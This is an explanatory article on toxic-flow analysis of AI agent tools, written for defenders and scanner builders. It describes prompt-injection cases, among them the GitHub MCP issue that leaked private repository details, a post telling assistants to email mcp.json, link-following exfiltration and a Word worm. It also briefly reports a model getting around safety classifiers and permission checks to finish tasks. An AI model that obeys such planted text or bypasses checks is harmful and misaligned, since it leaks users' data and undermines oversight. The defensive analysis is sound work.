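# Toxic-flow analysis: finding data-theft paths in the tools an AI agent can call

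## What is a toxic flow?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search or a function that sends email, and act on the results. A toxic flow is a possible sequence of tool calls that leads from text an attacker has written to some harm, most often the theft of the user's private data. In *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, an explainer from the software-security company Snyk, the sequence runs from attacker-controlled instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out, and every tool along the way can be working as its makers intended.

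Toxic-flow analysis looks for such sequences before they happen. A scanner works out which of the tools a user has connected to an agent can bring in a stranger's text, which can bring in private data and which can send data out, and warns when one agent has all three abilities. The danger comes from the combination, and how a tool's output reaches the model helps explain why.

### One model reads everything

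A language model by itself only produces text. It calls tools through a host, a program such as the chat application Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host shows the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The model writes out which tool it wants and with what arguments, and the host arranges the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides this cycle into seven steps. The risky step comes after a result arrives, when the model may answer the user or call another tool that the user never mentioned.

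Many tools reach the host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a lightweight program that offers a group of tools, such as those for handling files or email, and a user can connect several servers at once. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP development kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

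Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host opens a separate connection to each server, and no server should be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" another server. This is a sensible protection against a server that tries to collect data from the others. But the host also combines context from all the connections, and one model reads the combined text. Suppose a user connects an email server and a file server. The model can read an email through one, open a file through the other, and paste the file into a reply. Data can therefore travel from either server to the other, even though they have no direct connection.

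That matters more because models sometimes follow instructions that didn't come from their users. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request and the fetched web page end up in a single sequence of tokens, and the model has no dependable way to rank instructions by where they came from. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them. Willison's example is an email addressed to "Simon's assistant" that asks it to forward his password-reset messages and delete them from the inbox.

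Models vary from run to run, so the same planted text may work once and fail the next time. We can tell from a list of tools that an agent has the means for a theft, but not whether one will occur. Developers can make theft less likely, but the problem persisted in the summer of 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

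### Three roles a tool can play

An untrusted source is a tool whose output may contain text written by an attacker. Web search is one, and so is a tool that reads the user's inbox, since anyone can send an email. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source by whether its return value could contain attacker-controlled content, so a search tool is still a source even when every page it returns is harmless.

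A private-data holder is a tool that brings the user's confidential data into the agent's context. Examples include a function that reads local files and one that lists the user's contacts.

An outbound sink is a tool through which data can reach someone outside. Tools that send email or post to a web address are the obvious cases. Sinks are harder to enumerate than the other two because they don't always look like messaging tools. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any tool that can show the user a link to click, since the address can contain the stolen data.

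Zhao and colleagues call the same roles external ingestion, privacy access and network access, and their example uses a different server for each. A user asks for the latest social-media posts about a computer-security conference. An attacker has already published a post that contains the conference's name and a request, presented as a routine diagnostic, for any AI assistant to read the local file mcp.json and email its contents to a given address. That file holds the host's list of connected servers and often the keys to them. The model fetches the posts, opens the file and sends the email. The user gets the search results and, if the host runs tools without asking for approval, doesn't notice the theft.

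A tool can have more than one role. The inbox reader is both an untrusted source and a private-data holder, which is one reason email appears so often in these attacks.

### The GitHub case

The best-known toxic flow needed only one MCP server, the official one from GitHub. Developers keep code on GitHub in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a comment, on a public repository. The server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository.

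On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the AI-security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They had set up a demonstration account with a public repository holding a simple Pacman game and several private repositories holding personal projects and personal details. They then filed an issue on the Pacman repository, as any stranger could have done. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, also published on 26 May, reproduces the text of the issue. In it, the researchers praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. To fix this, they proposed reading the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories, writing a chapter about the author, and listing every other repository the author was working on. They added that the author did not care about privacy.

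The researchers then acted as the account's owner and asked Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request named a private project, Jupiter Star, and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

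No real user lost anything, and the attack works only if the user allows the tool calls. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, so a watchful user would have had several chances to stop it. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner respond that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

Each tool in the attack worked as intended. The issue reader returned an issue, the file reader returned files that the owner was entitled to read, and the pull-request tool opened a pull request. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an independent news report, also found no server bug. The server works with the user's own account, so the agent could read whatever the user could. Invariant Labs attributed the flaw to the agent system's architecture and concluded that GitHub alone could not remove it by patching the server. They called this sequence of tool calls a "toxic agent flow"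 and said that their own automated analyser had found it.

GitHub's changes to the server mostly support that conclusion. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) acknowledged that public issues and comments can carry instructions that trick agents, and began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. The check would have missed the Pacman leak, because a salary is not a credential. That December GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that strips invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests. It would not have removed the text of the Pacman issue, which was plain prose.

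The third change is an optional "lockdown mode" that withholds issues and comments in public repositories when their authors lack push access, the right to change the code. This stops the issue reader from being an untrusted source. But it also hides every honest bug report from a stranger, and those reports are much of the reason to have an agent read a public project's issues. The mode does not help if the planted text arrives through another server, for example from a web page, and the agent then reads the user's private repositories.

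### From a rule of thumb to a method

Willison's note on the GitHub case already used the phrase "lethal trifecta". He had been worrying about people who combine several MCP servers, but in this case a single server had all three elements. Three weeks later, his essay of 16 June 2025 turned the phrase into a general rule that an agent is open to theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He listed earlier attacks of this kind on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and others. The vendors had mostly fixed these quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who assemble tools from different makers have no single vendor to do this for them, and Willison advised them to avoid combining the three elements altogether.

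This is good advice, but few people can follow it by hand, because they would have to know what every connected tool can do. On 29 July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), which Snyk had already acquired (Snyk Labs, *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis*, 2025), introduced toxic flow analysis to automate the check, with a preview in its scanner MCP-scan. In ordinary software, the code fixes which functions run and in what order, but an agent may use any subset of its tools, and twenty tools have more than a million subsets. The method therefore models the possible sequences as a graph, notes for each tool how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could serve as a sink, and looks for sequences that would end in a breach.

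The terms "source" and "sink" come from taint analysis, a much older way of finding security holes in ordinary programs. Livshits and Lam (2005), in *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis*, explain it with a website that pastes a name typed by a visitor into a database query and runs the query. A visitor who types a fragment of query code instead of a name can get back every record in the table. This is SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection. The function that reads the visitor's input is the source, and the function that runs the query is the sink. Any data derived from the source is tainted, and the program is vulnerable if tainted data reaches the sink. Livshits and Lam's tool traced these paths through the code without running it, and found 29 security errors in nine applications, with 12 false alarms.

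Members of the Invariant team had applied the idea to agents a year before toxic flow analysis was named. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) defines a source as a tool whose output contains private data, and a sink as a tool that may send data to outsiders. Its example is an agent that summarises customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends the summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace chat service. Data can still leak to outsiders because Slack automatically opens links to preview them. A customer can write instructions in the feedback form that make the agent include a link with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in its address. When Slack previews the link, it sends those contents to the customer's server. The team showed that two widely used agent products had this vulnerability, and the providers fixed it.

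Livshits and Lam use "source" for the place where the attacker's input enters, while Balunović and colleagues use it for the place where the private data enters. Data theft by prompt injection needs both, since the attacker's text has to steer the model and the private data has to reach the sink. A toxic flow therefore has three roles, the two sources and the sink, whereas classical taint analysis uses only one source and a sink.

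In a Java program, an analyst can follow a tainted value from one variable to the next. In an agent, though, the value passes through a language model, which may paraphrase it, summarise it, or copy none of it and choose a different tool because of what it read. Cai and colleagues give this as the reason traditional taint tracking does not carry over directly. Balunović and colleagues had used a much coarser test, in which information can flow from one event to another if the agent saw the first before it reached the second. This test is cautious and flags many harmless sequences. Toxic-flow analysis is cautious in the same way, and when it runs as a configuration scan, before the agent has done anything, it doesn't even have an order of events to use.

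In a March 2026 post about proposed labels for tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers used the trifecta to explain why reviewing each label in isolation is a mistake, because a tool's risk in a session depends on what else is in that session.

### What the attacker can do

All of this assumes a rather weak attacker. In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker can place text where the victim's agent will later read it, such as in a forum post, a shared document or a web page, and controls an address that can receive the stolen data. The attacker cannot compromise the host, the model or any server, and cannot listen to or alter the traffic between them. Cai and colleagues use nearly the same threat model, and rule out any access to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

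Some attacks need even less than these modest powers. In the GitHub case, the data went into a public pull request, so the attacker didn't need an address to receive it. The attacker also doesn't have to know what the victim has stored or connected. In the Pacman issue, the attacker asked for all private repositories without naming any, and the model supplied the names.

The damage is limited to what the victim's host can reach. An agent with no access to the payroll system cannot leak payroll data, however good the planted instructions are.

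Toxic-flow analysis assumes that every server is honest, so it leaves out tool poisoning, a well-known attack that Invariant Labs also brought to light. In tool poisoning, a malicious server changes how the agent uses its tools. A scanner that labels tools from their descriptions depends on the assumption because it has to treat each description as honest, even if some are careless or incomplete.

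## How does a scanner build the tool graph and find a dangerous path?

A scanner needs to know which tools the agent has before it can draw a graph of them, and the host's settings don't usually list them.

### From a configuration file to a list of tools

A host records its MCP servers in a configuration file, such as the mcp.json file that Cursor keeps in the user's home folder. An entry for a local server gives the command that starts it and the command's arguments, which can affect how much the server can access. For example, if the last argument for a file server is a single slash, the server can read the entire disk. The entry doesn't normally list the server's tools, so the scanner has to get that list from the server.

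Agent Scan, the successor to MCP-scan, finds the configuration files on a machine, starts the local servers and retrieves the description of each tool. Starting a server means running whatever command the file contains, which is dangerous if the file came from a stranger. Agent Scan therefore shows the user each command and asks for permission to run it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar configurations in an isolated environment. If the user refuses, the graph omits that server's tools. The open-source scanner *mcp-audit* reads only the files unless the user tells it to connect. Without connecting, it can use only the command, the arguments and any descriptions stored in those files.

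A server that does answer returns each tool's name, description and argument schema. Since the July 2026 revision of the protocol, this list no longer varies between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A scanner should therefore get the same list as the host, at least until someone updates the server.

Some tools don't appear in any configuration file because the host supplies them. Cursor, for example, has a built-in terminal, and MCP-scan includes such tools only if the user asks. With that option on, Snyk Labs found a flow from Jira, a project-tracking service, through private-data tools to several sinks, including Cursor's terminal. A scanner that leaves out built-in tools could report that an agent has no sink when it has a very capable one.

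### Three sets and some arrows

Next, the scanner labels the tools. Agent Scan sends their names and descriptions to Snyk's service for analysis. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools. They gave a language model all the tools from one server at a time and asked which of the three roles each tool could play. Three reviewers checked the answers. Labels made from descriptions are sometimes wrong, but we'll assume for now that they are right.

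The labels define the set U of untrusted sources, the set P of private-data holders and the set S of outbound sinks. A tool can belong to several of these sets or to none.

The scanner then draws an arrow from tool *a* to tool *b* if something *a* returns can affect a later call to *b*, either by supplying text for its arguments or by leading the model to call it. Theft is possible if following the arrows from a tool in U and from a tool in P can lead to the same sink.

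On an ordinary host, the graph has an arrow from every tool to every other tool, because one model reads all the results. Each tool also has an arrow to itself, since a fetched page can lead the agent to fetch a second address. Zhao and colleagues call this a lack of "context-tool isolation" and consider it a root cause of these thefts. A host can remove some arrows by restricting what the agent may do, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and controlling interactions between servers.

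On such a host, a toxic flow that steals data exists exactly when U, P and S are all non-empty. If one set is empty, the theft lacks a necessary part. If none is empty, the agent can call any tool from each set in whatever order the attacker needs, because arrows connect them all. A program can check for such a flow in one pass over the list of tools, without building a graph.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines its data-leak flow similarly, by the three kinds of tool that must be present. It adds that one tool may belong to all three kinds.

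### An agent with eight tools

The example agent has the eight tools below. Its fetch tool can load any web address, so it is both a source and a sink.

| Tool | Roles | Triples that include it |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | U, S | 8 |
| search_issues | U | 4 |
| read_inbox | U, P | 8 |
| read_file | P | 6 |
| send_mail | S | 6 |
| write_file | none | 0 |
| calculator | none | 0 |
| get_time | none | 0 |

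U has three members, P has two and S has two. All are non-empty, so the scanner warns the user. To list the possible thefts, it can choose one tool from each set, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 triples. In four of these, one tool fills two places. In the triple (fetch, read_file, fetch), for example, the agent loads a web page with planted instructions, reads a private file and then requests an attacker's address that includes the file's contents.

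Twelve separate warnings would be repetitive. Since fetch and read_file are dangerous by themselves, a warning about fetch, read_file and send_mail adds little. Only four combinations are dangerous without containing a smaller dangerous combination:

- fetch and read_inbox
- fetch and read_file
- read_inbox and send_mail
- search_issues, read_file and send_mail

A scanner that works from labels only has to check an agent's full set of tools, because adding a tool never takes a role away. If the full set lacks a sink, so does every subset. If it has all three roles, the agent is already at risk, since it can call any of its tools. The scanner therefore doesn't have to go through every combination of tools, though Invariant Labs (2025) held that each one needs considering. Eight tools have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, counting the empty one, and 136 of these include all three roles.

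Invariant's remark does explain why agents are hard to test, since a tester can't try every sequence of calls. It also matters for a scanner, because some dangers arise only from a combination of tools, and labels on individual tools don't capture them.

### The fewest tools to remove

Suppose the user removes a set R of tools from the agent. If R contains all of U, all of P or all of S, one role is gone and no triple is left. Otherwise, at least one tool remains in each set, and those tools form a triple. The minimum number of tools the user must remove to break every triple is therefore the size of the smallest set, min(|U|, |P|, |S|).

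In the example, the minimum is min(3, 2, 2) = 2. The only pairs the user can disconnect to achieve this are the two sinks (fetch and send_mail) or the two private-data holders (read_inbox and read_file).

This includes the pair that looks most promising, fetch and read_inbox, which each appear in eight of the twelve triples, more than any other tool. Removing them eliminates eleven triples, but the remaining one, search_issues, read_file and send_mail, still lets an attacker steal the user's files by filing a bug report. The attack is harder, because a planted web page or email no longer works.

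Users rarely care about the number of tools for its own sake. If they give each tool a weight for how much its loss would matter, the same argument shows that the least disruptive fix is the one whose removed tools have the lowest total weight. A programmer who needs files and email for work would probably give up the two sinks.

A user can often keep a tool but restrict it so that it no longer acts as a source or a sink. If fetch can only load a few approved sites, and those sites don't pass data on to strangers, it stops being a sink. GitHub's lockdown mode applies a similar restriction to a source. In the example, it would take search_issues out of U, or nearly so, but fetch and read_inbox would still be there, so the scanner would still be right to warn.

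Connecting a new tool can undo a fix. For example, a user might disconnect fetch and send_mail, and a month later connect a tool that posts to a public forum. Two sources and two private-data holders are still connected, so the new sink creates four triples. It therefore makes sense to scan again whenever the list of tools changes.

### When the arrows matter

The graph becomes useful when something removes arrows, and the cleanest way to remove them is to split the tools between separate agents. Suppose one agent has read_inbox, read_file and write_file, and another has fetch, search_issues and send_mail. The calculator and the clock can go in either. The agents have separate contexts and share no data. The first has no sink and the second has no private-data holder, so none of the twelve triples is possible, although the user still has all eight tools. The inbox reader is the main reason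 for this split, because it is both a source and a private-data holder, so neither sink can be in the same agent.

If the first agent can send summaries of its work to the second, the graph has arrows from every tool of the first agent to every tool of the second, and private data can reach the sinks again. The attack doesn't need arrows in the other direction, because the second agent may itself read a planted bug report that tells it to email out everything in its context, which by then includes the summary.

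A scanner could easily miss that theft by looking only for paths that follow the usual description of the attack, from the attacker's text to the private data to the sink. Such a path needs an arrow from search_issues to read_file, and there isn't one. The scanner should instead look for a sink that both a source and a private-data holder can reach. On a single host, both searches always give the same result because all the arrows are there.

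Shared storage can also add arrows back to the graph. If one agent can write to a folder and another can read from it, text can pass between them through that folder, and the host may have no record of it.

A host can remove arrows within a single agent by blocking calls, but the rule has to be broad. If the host only forbids calling send_mail directly after fetch, the agent can call get_time in between, and the planted page will still be in its context when it writes the email. The rule therefore has to last for the rest of the conversation and cover every source and every sink. In the example, the agent could then load only one web page, because fetch is itself a sink. Blocking the sinks after any private read is usually less restrictive, though it would still stop the agent from looking something up online after opening a file.

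### MCPhound's graph

Some scanners draw the graph anyway. Ramsay Design, in *Your MCP Servers Are Safe. Your Config Isn't*, describes one called MCPhound, which takes a host's configuration file and looks for attacks that span several servers. (The Python package *mcphound* is a different scanner, mainly for supply-chain risks.)

MCPhound builds its graph in seven phases. It starts with a node for each server and each tool. It uses real tool definitions where it has them and otherwise infers the tools from tags that describe what a server can do. It adds nodes for capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and connects them to the tools that have them. It then adds nodes for the data each server can access and for the outside places where data can go. The sixth phase adds a central node, the host relay, with arrows to and from every tool. Finally, MCPhound marks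 the points where planted instructions can enter.

The relay is a compact way to show that every tool can reach every other. With eight tools, it takes 16 arrows, while direct arrows from each tool to every other would take 56.

MCPhound then searches this graph for 16 attack patterns, each pairing an entry capability with an exit capability. For example, TRIFECTA-FILE-NET pairs reading files with sending data over the network. The search is breadth-first, meaning it visits everything one step from the starting point, then everything two steps away, and so on until it reaches an exit. Starting from read_file, it reaches the relay in one step and every other tool in two. This happens whatever the tools are, so the search finds no pair of tools that you couldn't find by checking the list of labels.

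Ramsay Design's example has a file server and a web-fetching server, and the path runs from read_file through the relay to fetch. The path includes a private-data holder and a sink but names no untrusted source. That doesn't matter here because fetch is also a source, but in other setups the same pair of capabilities can match even when no tool lets in an attacker's text. MCPhound also matches capabilities across servers, and a search limited to cross-server matches would miss the GitHub theft, which needed only one server.

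Some patterns go beyond simple theft. In another of Ramsay Design's examples, the agent uses a file server to write a Git settings file containing a filter that runs shell commands, and then uses a Git server to trigger it. Neither server offers a shell, but together they let the agent run shell commands, which can send data anywhere. Here a scanner does have to consider combinations of tools, as Invariant Labs said. The write_file tool has no role in the eight-tool example, but it would if the user connected a Git server. A scanner can catch this only if someone has already written a pattern for the combination.

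### What goes into the score

Having found a path, MCPhound gives it a score:

path risk = (1 − minimum friction) × hop decay

Friction measures how hard it is for data to get through a node, and the minimum is the lowest value on the path. Hop decay is 1 for a path of one or two steps and 0.85ⁿ for a longer path of *n* steps, which is about 0.61 for three steps and 0.52 for four. In the example with the file and web servers, the minimum friction is 0.05 and the path has two steps, so MCPhound scores the path 0.95 and rates it critical.

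Most of the inputs are matters of judgement. MCPhound puts each server in a trust tier (Official, Enterprise or Community), sets its friction by tier, and lowers the friction for servers with security flaws listed in public records. Its developer chose the tiers, the friction for each tier, the 0.85 and the list of patterns, and Ramsay Design cites no attack data for any of them. At best, the score therefore helps the user decide which warning to read first, and a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 per cent chance of theft.

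Even for that purpose, the formula has some odd features. The shortest route between any two tools on the same host is two steps, because it goes through the relay. The decay is therefore the same for all such pairs, and friction alone decides their order. So the ranking largely reflects who made the servers. That makes little sense for toxic flows, in which the attacker doesn't have to break into a server because every tool does what its makers intended. The GitHub theft went through GitHub's official server, and it would have been no harder if the code had been flawless.

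The choice of the minimum friction is also strange. Data has to get through every node on a path, so one would expect the hardest node to set the limit. With the minimum, a single weak server gives the whole path a high score, however strong the others are. This caution is reasonable in a warning system, but it makes the ranking coarser. The stated rule also gives official servers without known flaws high friction, yet the path in the example gets a friction of 0.05 even though both its servers are official.

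### From a ranking to a suggested fix

MCPhound gives two kinds of repair advice, one of which is to identify chokepoints, the nodes that appear in the largest share of the paths. In the example, fetch appears in two out of three paths. Chokepoints are only a guide to where to look first, because removing the busiest nodes can leave a route open, as the eight-tool agent shows.

The other kind of advice is a hitting set, a set of changes that touches every path at least once. Finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general, so MCPhound and *mcp-audit* both use a greedy method. The method picks the item that breaks the most paths, sets those paths aside, and repeats until none are left. On the eight tools, it would start with fetch or read_inbox, which tie at eight triples each. After fetch, it would pick send_mail, which is in all four remaining triples. After read_inbox, it would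 pick read_file for the same reason. Either way, it picks two tools, the fewest that can break every path.

The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set of changes, although Ramsay Design describes its result that way. If read_chat (U, P) and post_message (S) replace fetch, there are three sources, three private-data holders and two sinks, which make 18 triples. The two readers, read_inbox and read_chat, are in ten triples each and the sinks are in nine each, so the greedy method removes one reader and then the other. Two triples remain, and it has to remove a third tool to break them. Disconnecting the two sinks would have been enough. When the paths are triples on a single host, a scanner can do better by counting the three sets and suggesting that the user disconnect the smallest.

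For the file and web servers, MCPhound's suggested fix is to restrict the file server to the user's project folder instead of the whole disk. This protects private keys stored elsewhere on the disk. But if the project itself is confidential, read_file is still a private-data holder, and the agent can still send the project's contents out with fetch.

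## Are all three roles needed for harm?

Data theft by prompt injection requires all three roles. Each role supplies a step the attacker needs, so removing all the tools in just one role prevents the theft, even if the model readily obeys the injected instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide, shows this with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads and answers its user's mail. A spam message tells the bot to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. Any one of three restrictions would stop the theft. The bot's developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. They could run it in a test environment with no real data. Or they could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

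Removing a role prevents data theft only if the role is completely gone. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had limited the web-fetching tool in its chat application to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so a planted page couldn't make the model put private data into a new address. But the tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Ayush Paul built a site that asked the model to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Each request gave the site another letter, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

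An example in *Security threats in agentic systems*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitLab, has a similar gap. It splits a code-review agent into a reader, which can open the proposed change and other files, and a writer, which can only post comments. The writer never sees the attacker's text, and GitLab presents the design as secure. But the reader passes its notes to the writer, and this reconnects the roles as shared summaries did for the divided eight-tool agent. An attacker can plant text that tells the reader to include a password in the notes, and the writer may then post it in public.

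### Harm without theft

Data theft is only one thing an attacker might want. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists four others: inserting malicious code, gaining wider access, disrupting work and keeping access for later. An attacker who wants to delete a user's files doesn't need to read them or receive any data. The attack needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do damage. Invariant Labs gives this two-part flow its own warning code.

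A worm for Microsoft Word can do harm without any private data leaving the victim's machine. Håkon Måløy, whose work Willison describes, hid instructions in a document that a victim later used as source material in Copilot, Word's AI assistant. Copilot could then alter the document the victim was writing and copy the hidden instructions into it, so the new document could spread the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy's findings came out, and still had no remedy for the whole class of attack.

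The eight-tool agent has the same gap. If a user disconnects fetch and send_mail, the agent has no sink, so the three-role rule no longer triggers a warning. But search_issues and read_inbox can still bring in planted text, and write_file can still overwrite the user's work.

Suppose D is the set of tools that can do serious damage. Destruction is possible whenever U and D are both non-empty. To prevent both theft and destruction, the user has to remove either all of U, or all of D and all of either P or S. If D contains only write_file, each option means removing three tools, whereas removing two was enough to prevent theft alone.

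Even that depends on what counts as damage. If the user removes write_file and the two private-data holders, send_mail remains, and Meta's guide warns that planted instructions can make a bot send phishing messages to its user's friends. If send_mail also belongs in D, the user has to remove four tools. Removing every tool in U works under either definition, but the agent can then no longer read the web, the inbox or bug reports.

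Some harm needs only one of the three roles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, mentions attackers who try to bias an agent's opinion while it shops for its user. The attacker's text affects the agent's answer, and the user acts on it. A scanner that warned about this would have to warn about every agent that can read a web page.

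### Harm without an attacker

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out a threat model for agents that manage computer clusters. One of its categories is "benign failure", in which a model error, a hallucination or a feedback loop leads to harmful actions with no adversary present. Private data can leak this way too. For example, a user might ask an agent to post a progress report on a public page, and the model might include a customer's name from a private file to add detail. This leak requires a private-data holder and a sink, but no untrusted source.

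Models sometimes overstep without any planted text. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored its use inside the company and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish its user's task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs. The institute had given the agents hacking challenges with safety classifiers off, so its figure is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would misbehave.

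It seems reasonable for a configuration scan not to warn about private data and a sink alone, as long as users know that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks. The eight-tool agent has four such pairs, and almost any agent that can open a file and send an email has at least one. The list of tools doesn't show whether a particular message is a mistake, since the user may have asked the agent to send the file. A check that watches the session has a better chance of telling the difference.

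### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's guide, published on 31 October 2025, tries to cover more than theft with a rule that is still easy to remember. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

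An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need some other reliable check.

"Changing state" covers any action that alters something, such as deleting a file or making a payment, so property C includes more than outbound sinks. Property B includes more than private-data holders, because some systems matter for reasons other than secrecy.

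Willison welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covers only theft. He later objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without any access to private data, and that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B can therefore write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

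Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection by treating the danger as part of property B. A tool that deletes important files has property C because it changes state, and property B because the files matter. If the agent also reads an untrusted source, it has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision. Read this way, the rule doesn't permit the pair that worried Willison.

A scanner can miss harmful flows if it applies Meta's rule with the trifecta's labels. A payment tool may return nothing confidential, so a scanner that treats B as "brings in private data" would detect only A and C, and would let a stranger's web page trigger a payment. Applying the rule properly requires knowing which systems are sensitive, and that often depends on the user. For example, write_file works the same way on a folder of scratch files as on a folder of tax records.

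The other permitted pairs can also lead to harm. An agent with A and B can still give its user a misleading answer, and one with B and C can still make a damaging mistake. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against these problems.

Counting properties by session can also miss an attack when an agent has a memory. *ASTELD* (2026), which examines the personal agent OpenClaw, describes an attack that rewrites the agent's memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. For example, an agent might read the web in one session, with properties A and C, and handle private files in the next, with B and C. It obeys the rule both times, but if a web page planted an instruction in its memory, the second session has all three properties.

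Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the internet first, then permanently turn off communication before opening internal systems. The planted text is still in the context, so the host must also block changes to those systems to keep the agent from damaging them.

Human approval, the fallback, is also weaker than it sounds. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request partway through each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, an automated check in its coding agent Claude Code, would have blocked 89 per cent of these actions. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the human refusal rate is low even without it. GitLab says that its chat agents, which can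 have the full trifecta, rely mainly on human approval.

### Why theft is possible but not certain

An agent with all three roles must still follow the planted instruction to cause harm, and how often it does so depends on the model and the test. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, so the 2026 results below are all for Claude models. The Opus 4.6 rates come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The other Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison describes the email challenge and the Claude Code test.

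| Model and date | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.6, June | Public challenge to extract a secret by email, 6,000 attempts | None |
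| Opus 4.8 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July | Same benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, July | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, July | Claude Code in auto mode, 72 scenarios, 720 attempts | None |

How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, more than one in six first attempts succeeded. Newer models have improved. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), although in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 has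 improved too.

Even if all *n* independent attempts fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). That upper limit is 2.3 per cent for the 129 browser scenarios and 0.4 per cent for the 720 attempts on Claude Code. But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so if repeats of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 4 per cent.

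These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and attackers can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison summarises, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Those defences are older than the models in the table, so the same rates don't apply here, but adaptive attacks probably still succeed more often than fixed ones.

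Even a low success rate can be worth an attacker's time, because planted text takes almost no effort to copy. If Gray Swan's benchmark were representative, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of a thousand Opus 5 agents would expect to succeed against about 20.

Willison accepts that the models have become much harder to trick, but he still advises against relying on them where an attack could do irreversible damage. One of Anthropic's engineers joked that the company should have called its post on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. He says it works 80 per cent of the time. The attack gets the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run ordinary-looking code that loads a malicious file from the archive. The model never obeys a planted instruction, as a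 reader pointed out to Willison, so a test of whether models follow such instructions wouldn't measure this attack.

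## What do the open-source scanners check, and how do their rules differ?

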